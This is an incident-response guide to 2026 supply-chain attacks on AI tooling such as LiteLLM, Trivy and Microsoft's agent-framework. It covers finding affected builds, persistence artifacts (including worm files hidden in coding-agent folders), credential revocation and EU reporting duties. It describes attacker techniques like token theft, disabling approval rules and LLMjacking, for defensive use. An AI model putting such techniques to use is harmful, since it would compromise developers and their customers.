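Isolating the machine first removes most of this conflict. According to Snyk, the service deletes files only after it receives an error response, so deletion should never start on a machine with no network connection. The company can then revoke the token immediately from another computer. The disconnection has to be complete, because the service might treat a web filter's "403 Forbidden" page as GitHub rejecting the token. The machine should stay offline until someone has stopped the service and deleted its file.

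This order doesn't protect an infected machine that nobody has found yet, which is another reason to back up developers' laptops. Temporary build machines rarely have a home directory worth saving, so there is no reason to delay revocation for them.

### Where to look

Lock files are a good place to start because they include transitive dependencies. A search of requirements files for "litellm" would miss a project that gets LiteLLM through an agent framework. The search should cover every branch and the repository's history, since a bot may have added the malicious version and a developer may have reverted it a few hours later. However, a lock file shows only what a build was supposed to install.

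Build logs show what it did install. The scripts that LiteLLM published in March search the logs of every GitHub or GitLab job in an organisation, but they have two gaps besides their short default time range:

- If a log has expired, or the user lacks permission to read it, the script skips the job without a warning. Its final message can be "No matches found" when it has read hardly any logs.
- The search pattern allows one character between the package name and the version. It finds pip's `litellm-1.82.8` but not `litellm==1.82.8`, the form uv uses to list what it has installed. More than a quarter of the downloads of that version that FutureSearch counted came through uv.

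A company that sends all its downloads through a package proxy has a better record, because the proxy logs the time, file name and requesting machine for each request. These records include installs by editor plugins and coding agents, which leave no build log. Without a proxy, someone has to search each machine. FutureSearch advised checking uv's cache and the virtual environments of CI/CD pipelines as well as the main Python installation.

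Container image tags can move, so a team has to compare the launch history with the image's digest, the hash of its contents. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) gives the digest of the malicious October image, which was the same on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. HackerNoon recommends also checking the earlier layers of images a company builds itself, since one build step may have installed the package and a later one removed it.

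Many build machines no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. The logs, images, packages and build caches they produced may survive. If an exposed build left no log, the team should assume it installed the release.

### Searching a wider period

Published exposure windows can be wrong, as LiteLLM's 40-minute figure was in March, or accurate but easy to misread. Menow.fr gives the October window as 13:39 to 15:23 French time, which is 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. A team that searched UTC logs from 13:39 to 15:23 would have started 16 minutes after PyPI blocked the release.

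In October, download services also stopped serving the release at different times: PyPI at 13:23, GitHub's container registry at 13:51 and Docker Hub at 14:20. The start of the search window needs to move back by the length of the longest build, because a job that began at 11:30 may have reached its install step at 11:45.

Old copies can extend the exposure period much further. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malicious March files stayed reachable on PyPI's download servers after PyPI had removed them from its index. uv's lock file stores a direct address for each file, so a machine using a lock file written at 11:00 could have downloaded the malicious version that evening.

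It is therefore better to search for the version number with no end date. Time limits are useful mainly for records that don't include a version, such as a log line that reads only "installing dependencies".

### When the search finds nothing

A machine without malicious files may still have run them. Suppose a developer installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on a laptop at 11:00 and upgraded to a clean version the next week. Snyk found that the package's file list included the startup hook, so pip would have deleted the hook with the old version. The laptop would look clean, although the attacker had its SSH keys. LiteLLM warned in October that the absence of malicious files does not prove that a machine was unaffected.

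Searching for known file names can also miss affected machines. The first malicious release of Microsoft's `agent-framework` used a startup hook named `agent_framework_meta.pth`, while the second used `af_runtime_diag.pth`, and Read warns that a search for the first set of names misses the second version. Both releases sent data to the same webhook.site address, so a network search would cover both. However, the connection was encrypted, so an ordinary network log would show only the site's name, and developers also visit the site for legitimate reasons.

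Captured traffic can't narrow down what the October attacker took, either. Park explains that the stealer encrypted the data with a key that only the attacker can recover. A team that waits for proof of exactly which secrets left the machine will probably never get it.

### Forty builds in 104 minutes

Suppose a company ran 40 builds that use LiteLLM during the 104 minutes when PyPI served the October release. Twenty-eight used a lock file and 12 were unpinned. That unpinned share, 30 percent, is plausible. Park cites a count by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, roughly a fifth of LiteLLM's normal traffic over that time. (This is well below the 79,000 to 119,000 that the March share would have predicted.)

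The company checks the logs and finds:

| Builds | How they installed LiteLLM | What the evidence shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Lock file from before the attack | Log shows an older version | Not affected |
| 1 | Lock file that a bot refreshed at 12:10 | Log shows 1.107.0 | Affected |
| 7 | Unpinned | Log shows 1.107.0 | Affected |
| 2 | Unpinned, through an internal mirror with an outdated package list | Log shows 1.106.2 | Not affected |
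| 3 | Unpinned | No log | Treat as affected |

Eleven builds count as affected, including one that had a lock file. Counting only the unpinned builds would have missed that one and included two safe builds.

The company can start revoking credentials before it has this table. If all 40 builds use the same deployment key, one confirmed installation is enough reason to replace it. Sorting the builds matters for credentials that only some of them could reach.

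The 11 build machines were temporary and no longer exist, so they can't be isolated. But two of the builds produced container images that the company has since started on six servers, where the malware runs each time Python starts. A search by image digest also finds a test server, unconnected with any of the 40 builds, that downloaded LiteLLM's `latest` image at 14:05, 42 minutes after PyPI had blocked the package. These are the seven servers to disconnect.

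### What survives an uninstall

Uninstalling a package removes the files that its own list names. Malware that has already run may have put other files elsewhere, and installing an older version doesn't touch those. Security teams call this persistence. The 2026 attacks on AI tooling left different things to look for:

| Malicious release | What the malware may have left behind |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | A program named `sysmon.py` that starts as a system service, and privileged containers on every node of a Kubernetes cluster |
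| TanStack and related packages, May | The `gh-token-monitor` service, and files named `router_runtime.js` or `setup.mjs` in `.claude` and `.vscode` folders |
| LiteLLM, October | A background process that fetches new code, with a lock file at `/tmp/remote_code_loader.lock` |
| agent-framework, November | Nothing found outside Python's `site-packages` folder |

The March malware requires the widest search because a single infected container could have compromised servers that never installed LiteLLM. If the malware found a Kubernetes service account's credentials, it tried to start a container on every machine in the cluster, with access to that machine's whole disk, and to install the same `sysmon.py` program there. HackerNoon suggests looking in the cluster's system area for containers with "node-setup" in their names.

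Coding-agent folders are easy to overlook. According to Tox, the worm's copies in `.claude` and `.vscode` survive `npm uninstall` because they are outside the normal package folder. Code repositories can contain the same folders, as they did after ChainDrop. A developer who rebuilds a laptop and then opens an infected repository in VS Code could infect it again, so the repositories need checking before anyone opens them on a clean machine.

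If the malicious code ran on a laptop or long-lived server, the safest course is to rebuild the machine from a clean base. Deleting the known malicious files is reasonable as a stopgap, or if a team can show that the code never ran. Container images need to be rebuilt without cached layers, since the build cache may contain the malicious package. If the March malware reached a cluster's machines, they need rebuilding too.

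The case for rebuilding is less obvious with `agent-framework`. IT-Administrator reports that the stealer downloaded no further malware and stayed active only while its files remained in `site-packages`. Researchers still recommended rebuilding, and ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft told users that returning to a clean version is not enough. Analyzing the package's code can't rule out that an attacker used the stolen credentials to log in and change something else on the same machine.

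### What must exist beforehand

Most of what this procedure needs has to exist before an attack, including an inventory of the packages and image digests in each build and on each server. SCA tools can supply this inventory. It should also cover laptops, editor plugins and MCP servers, since the March release reached FutureSearch through one of these.

Finding affected machines also requires logs that last long enough. GitHub keeps build logs for 90 days by default, so logs from the March attack would have expired in late June. A company that first learned it was affected from Hudson Rock's August analysis would have had no build logs left to check unless it had stored copies elsewhere.

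Those copies should be stored where build accounts can't delete them. In October the attacker used a third engineer's account to erase LiteLLM's workflow records, which limited what investigators could see. Good logs also let outsiders check a company's conclusions. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company finished its internal investigation on 27 May and then gave the security firm Mandiant access to its log environment for an independent audit.

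Rebuilding requires clean packages. In March, PyPI's block covered the clean versions of LiteLLM too. After the November attack, Microsoft closed the Agent Framework's source repository, and at the end of the month it still couldn't say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN. A company that has stored a copy of the last approved version can rebuild without waiting for PyPI or Microsoft.

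Some steps need a person with the authority to cause an outage. Disconnecting an AI gateway stops every application that depends on it, and pausing the release pipeline may delay an urgent fix. In October, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. A company should name the people who can make these decisions, with a deputy for each, and agree that they may act on suspicion.

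Those people also have to be reachable at night. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM's team learned of the October release shortly before 6 a.m. in California and had it blocked on PyPI by 6:23. The Docker images stayed up until 7:20 because the team first had to wake the people with access to that registry. That 57-minute delay was longer than the entire November attack on `agent-framework`. An on-call list should cover each registry, cloud account and code host separately, with phone numbers stored somewhere people can still reach when the company's own systems are offline.

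## Replacing exposed credentials and telling those affected

Disconnecting an infected machine stops it from sending out more secrets, but the attacker still has the copies already taken and can use them from anywhere. A stolen key works until the service that issued it stops accepting it.

Revocation makes a credential stop working, and rotation replaces it with a new one. People often say "rotate" for both, which hides the common mistake of replacing a stolen key without revoking it. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets a user account hold two access keys at once so that a team can move its programs to a new key without an outage. If the team doesn't then revoke the old key, the thief's copy still works. Revoking the old key without a replacement locks out the company's own programs as well as the thief.

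time a thief can use a credential = time of revocation − time of theft

The date of the new credential doesn't appear in this formula.

### What complete replacement takes

A team first has to list every credential the infected machine could reach, which is usually far more than anyone remembers. BoostSecurity counted over 230 secrets that the LiteLLM build job running Trivy could reach, including PyPI logins, cloud keys, production database addresses and keys for dozens of model providers. If each took ten minutes to replace, one person would need 38 hours. The October attacker began trying stolen AWS keys after about four and a half hours, and replacing all 230 secrets in that time would take nine people working in parallel.

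The list also has to include whatever each credential gives access to. A stolen token for source code exposes every secret saved in the repositories it can read, and some of those secrets may give access to further systems. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker moved from one key to a whole organisation this way.

A rough order of priority is:

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | How to end the thief's access |
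|---|---|---|
| Administrator logins for code hosts, cloud accounts and secret stores | Read or create other credentials | Revoke them and end all open sessions |
| Publishing tokens | Send malware to the company's own users | Revoke them at the registry and check for unexpected releases |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Take money that nobody can recover | Move the funds, since nobody can revoke a wallet's key |
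| Cloud and AI model keys | Run up bills and read stored data | Deactivate them, then delete them |
| Database passwords | Copy customer data | Change them and close open connections |
| SSH keys | Log in to servers | Remove the public key from every server that accepts it |

Once the infected machines are offline, the work goes best in this order:

1. Revoke the credentials that can read or create others.
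2. Revoke everything else on the list together.
3. Create the replacements on a clean machine, with only the permissions each program needs, and store them where no old credential can read them.
4. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.
5. Search the logs for misuse, starting from the earliest possible theft.

Revoking all the credentials at once can cause an outage. A team can shorten the outage by preparing the new credentials beforehand and switching over within minutes, as long as it keeps them out of the compromised systems until then.

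Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) shows why step 4 matters. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined credentials stolen in March and contacted one of the affected organisations, which he describes as one of the biggest American technology companies. The company told him it had rotated all its exposed credentials. Its disclosure policy allowed testing, so he tried them, and almost every one worked. The company may well have created new credentials without revoking the old ones.

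A search for misuse should cover anything the attacker added, because a new account or access key still works after all the original credentials are replaced. In October, LiteLLM found an unexpected user account with an innocuous name in one of its internal systems, according to Help Net Security. Another trace to look for is a public repository named `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account. The March Trivy malware tried to create one and upload the stolen data there if it couldn't reach its own server.

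### Build systems that can request new tokens

Some build systems store no cloud password. Instead, a rule in the cloud account lets a particular repository or machine request a short-lived token whenever a build needs one. This is safer than storing a key, but replacing every stored secret does not remove the access, because an attacker who can still run code in that build can request another token.

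The stealer in Microsoft's `agent-framework` tried to request such tokens in November. StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens already issued, Help Net Security reports. StepSecurity advised teams to review which workflows the cloud account trusts and which roles it gives them. Its analysis shows that the code requested tokens, but not whether any cloud service issued one.

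The team has to end any open sessions. AWS, for instance, lets an administrator deny all requests from sessions that began before a chosen time. The team should then narrow the role's trust rule, for example from "any workflow in this repository" to the one workflow that deploys from the main branch, and cut the role's permissions down to what that workflow uses. It should also look for trust rules that nobody on the team created. An attacker with enough rights could add a rule that trusts their own repository, and would then no longer need the victim's build system.

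### Trivy, whose new credentials may have leaked

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes two failed attempts to cut off an attacker's access. LiteLLM believes that Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner, leaked its publishing token. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's GitHub workflows and took an access token with broad rights. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

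Aqua did not revoke the exposed credentials all at once. According to its advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026) reproduces, the replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to steal the new secrets.

Replacing exposed credentials one at a time can let an attacker steal the replacements. Suppose a pipeline uses credentials A and B, and an attacker has both. On Monday the team revokes A and saves a new A in the pipeline's settings. B still works and can start a job that reads those settings, so that night the attacker uses B to copy the new A. On Tuesday the team revokes B and considers the work finished, but the attacker still has the new A, which works. Revoking both A and B before saving any replacement would have prevented this.

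Aqua describes this only as a possibility, and an old credential that nobody replaced would explain the later attack equally well. Some outside evidence suggests that the replacement was slow and awkward. Boost Security's *20 days later trivy compromise act ii* first reported that Aqua had never replaced its automation account's token, then corrected that claim. Scheduled jobs that needed the token started failing on 28 February and recovered 36 hours later, which suggests that Aqua revoked it before the new one had reached every job. Such failures are one reason teams replace credentials one at a time.

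At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used the same automation account to release a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 and redirect the version tags of its GitHub components. Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38, but it lists `trivy-action` as affected until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, when Aqua had been replacing credentials intermittently for three weeks, the attacker uploaded two more malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

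### From Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing token

The malicious version of Trivy collected credentials from the build systems that ran it but still performed the scan, so the jobs seemed normal. LiteLLM's pipeline kept its PyPI credentials where the scanner could read them, and somebody used them to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 less than five days after the Trivy attack.

The exact route is still unclear. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points to LiteLLM's scan script, which always installed the newest Trivy from Aqua's Linux package repository, but that repository supplied only clean copies in the runs BoostSecurity sampled. LiteLLM's workflows didn't use `trivy-action` either. If Trivy is the source, the most likely route is a developer or a build job that downloaded the malicious program from GitHub or ran the Docker image.

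LiteLLM could also have broken this chain. Aqua published safe versions and guidance on 20 March, and by 22 March it was telling users to replace every secret that an affected pipeline could reach. If LiteLLM had revoked its PyPI token before 24 March, a copy stolen through Trivy would no longer have worked. But the team had only a few days to act, over a weekend, and may not have known it had run the malicious version.

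Afterwards, LiteLLM replaced more than the credentials it knew the thief had. Dholakia and Jaff write that the company deleted or rotated all "impacted or adjacent" keys, including those for PyPI, GitHub and Docker, and replaced its maintainer accounts. It also moved to trusted publishing and began signing its container images. IT-Administrator reports that the company allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish.

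### The key LiteLLM did not revoke

The October attack on LiteLLM began with the master key that a public configuration file had exposed on 27 May. Staff overwrote the commit and, according to Jensen and Wang, identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked this one. Overwriting a commit doesn't withdraw a secret, because GitHub can still serve the old version to anyone who has its address, and people may already have copied the secret.

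The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter an experimental platform for coding agents. The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and it had the personal token of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with all the owner's rights. A well-designed setup would have used a token for a separate service account, limited to proposing changes in a few repositories. The GitHub command-line tool had issued the owner's token after a two-factor login, so GitHub didn't require a second factor again, even for sensitive changes.

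The attacker used the owner's rights to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows sent out whatever secrets the build system held, including two more engineers' tokens and credentials for other internal systems.

The attacker then tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal, but the repository's approval rules blocked it. The attacker used the owner's token to turn those rules off and pushed the change directly. The change pointed the release process at `Berri-AI/litellm`, a repository whose name differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen. An alert on that change might have let someone stop the release, if they had read it in time.

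The unrevoked key made the attack possible. LiteLLM had also relaxed its office-laptop rule that week, so two engineers' tokens were enough to start and approve the release. The attacker could otherwise have used the owner's token to remove the rule, but that would have left another conspicuous entry in the logs.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the release's 104 minutes on PyPI, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) attributes to ClickPy download statistics. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) says the attacker tried stolen AWS logins four and a half hours after the upload, while Help Net Security says it was four and a half hours after the theft. By Martin's timing, a user who heard of the attack when LiteLLM's own team did, shortly before 13:00 UTC, had about three hours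 to revoke an AWS key. The attacker checked whether each account could use the AI models on Amazon Bedrock, a sign of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at the victim's expense. In a few accounts the attacker also listed users, roles and access keys. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrongly suspected that the intruder had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens in its logs. Two days later it traced the attack to the May key. The company had decided to treat every token, key and authenticator it owned as stolen. If it had replaced only the credentials it first suspected were exposed, it might have missed the master key again.

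On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images, and a week later it published the new key's fingerprint. Its March instructions had told users to check images against the old key, so anyone who followed them had to switch to the new one. Since mid-November LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so there is one fewer secret to steal.

### OpenAI's month-long certificate replacement

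OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a case where revoking one credential immediately would have harmed users. The 11 May worm infected two employees' devices and reached the internal code repositories that those employees could open. OpenAI found that the attacker had taken a limited amount of credential material and no other information or code.

OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, ended their sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. It also hired an outside forensics firm and found no misuse of the stolen credentials. After the axios attack in March, it had started to introduce a waiting period for new packages, but neither device had received that setting.

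The repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. With a stolen signing certificate, an attacker could make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. But revoking the macOS certificate immediately would have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's real apps. OpenAI announced the problem on 13 May and set the revocation for 12 June, which gave Mac users 30 days to update.

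The delay was defensible because OpenAI had blocked the most dangerous use of the certificate without revoking it. By default, macOS opens a downloaded app only if Apple has also checked and approved it, a step called notarization. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app unless a user deliberately bypassed the check. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations for anything it hadn't signed, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found misuse.

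Aqua's old tokens also stayed valid after it began replacing them, but unlike OpenAI's old certificate, they let a thief read the new ones. A company can reasonably delay revoking a credential if a thief can't use it to get the replacement and something else blocks its main use. A publishing token or a cloud key rarely meets either condition.

### What the August figures count

In August 2026 several companies published estimates of how many organisations the March attackers had stolen secrets from. Hudson Rock identified 2,488 corporate domains in 118,829 data dumps from build machines. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated close to 2,500 organisations from about 434,000 stolen files. It stressed that its figures show exposure, not confirmed breaches. An organisation counts as exposed if its secrets are in the data, even if nobody has used them.

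The figures also cover more than LiteLLM's victims. Corgea (2026) reports StepSecurity's count of 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations for 19 to 24 March, a period that starts with the Trivy attack. It also reports that the security company SOCRadar believes many of the organisations lost their secrets through Trivy. Hudson Rock's technology chief attributed the whole haul to a 40-minute LiteLLM window, but that window was wrong, and LiteLLM was probably not the only source. PyPI recorded about 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, so if all the files came from LiteLLM, each download would have had to produce almost four on average. That is possible, since the malware could run more than once on a machine, but Trivy is a more plausible source for many of them.

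The count of domains could be too high or too low. Hudson Rock describes a dump that seemed to belong to the radio company SiriusXM until server names showed that it came from a subsidiary, AdsWizz. One organisation can own several domains, which raises the count. But many of the files contain passwords and keys with no company name, email address or internal server to identify the owner, so some victims are missing from the list. Hudson Rock is contacting the organisations it can identify, but it can't notify the rest. A company that ran an affected version of Trivy or LiteLLM in March should therefore replace its credentials without waiting to be notified.

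### Whom to tell, and through which channel

The registry should be notified first, because it can block the malicious release and invalidate publishing tokens. Willison (2026), in *26th March 2026*, reports that the AI assistant Claude confirmed the malicious code in the March LiteLLM release and then suggested the PyPI contact address to the engineer who reported it. A company whose publishing token has leaked should tell the registry even if no malicious version has appeared yet.

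Customers need to know which versions or images they may have received and which of their secrets the company held. These secrets can include access to customers' systems if the company runs software for them. During the March attack, the intruder made 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public in just over three minutes, and BoostSecurity lists several that belonged to customers' production deployments. Those customers had reason to act even if they had never installed the malicious release.

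An attacker may control the channel a company normally uses to warn those affected. At 11:48 UTC on 24 March, a researcher opened a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. At 12:49, somebody using a LiteLLM maintainer's hijacked account closed it without comment. Other accounts then buried it under replies such as "Thanks, that helped!", and BoostSecurity classed 293 of the 334 comments as filler. A warning should also go out by a route the stolen credentials can't reach, such as email or a separately hosted status page, and by phone to the customers most at risk.

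A useful notice tells readers what to do before it explains what happened. Two days after the attack, OpenAI gave Mac users a deadline, told everyone that their passwords and API keys were unaffected, and warned against installers sent by email or chat. Robert (2026), in *trivy act iv aqua security response*, criticises Aqua for publishing its detailed account 13 days after the attack, although its first advisories came quickly. An early notice may contain mistakes. LiteLLM left its mistaken October updates online, marked them as outdated and linked to the corrected account, so that readers who had acted on the first version could see what had changed.

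### Reporting deadlines in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026, so they cover the October and November attacks and not the spring ones. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Severe incidents include those that have put, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's systems, which closely describes a hijacked release.

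Two other EU laws may apply to the same attack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure.

| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of the affected product | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware, final report a month after that |
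| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations with a significant incident | Within 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| GDPR | Whoever controls the personal data | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Further details as they emerge |

(For an exploited vulnerability, the Cyber Resilience Act's final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lengthening the GDPR's limit to 96 hours.)

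The first report under the Cyber Resilience Act can be short, but it must state whether the company suspects a malicious act and, where relevant, the EU countries where it knows the product is available. The company submits it through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. LiteLLM's maker sells a paid edition, so the Act probably covers the company if it supplies the EU market. The company learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC on 21 October, so its first deadline would have been about the same time the next day. It published its root-cause account 56 hours after learning of the release, so it had the material for the fuller report in time.

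People who publish open-source code without making money from it have no such duty, and foundations that support open-source projects have a lighter one. Manufacturers face fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the incident and how to protect themselves, where appropriate in a format that security tools can process.

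A company that only installed a malicious release has no duty under this Act unless the theft endangers a product it sells. The theft of signing certificates like OpenAI's would probably trigger the duty, since they could help an attacker pass off malicious code as the company's own. But OpenAI's certificates were stolen four months before the duty began.

The GDPR is more likely to apply to ordinary victims. A stolen database password isn't necessarily a breach of personal data, but it becomes one if somebody uses it to read customer records. A company that finds such access has 72 hours to report it. If the database keeps no access logs, the company can't rule out that somebody read the records, and still has to decide whether to report.
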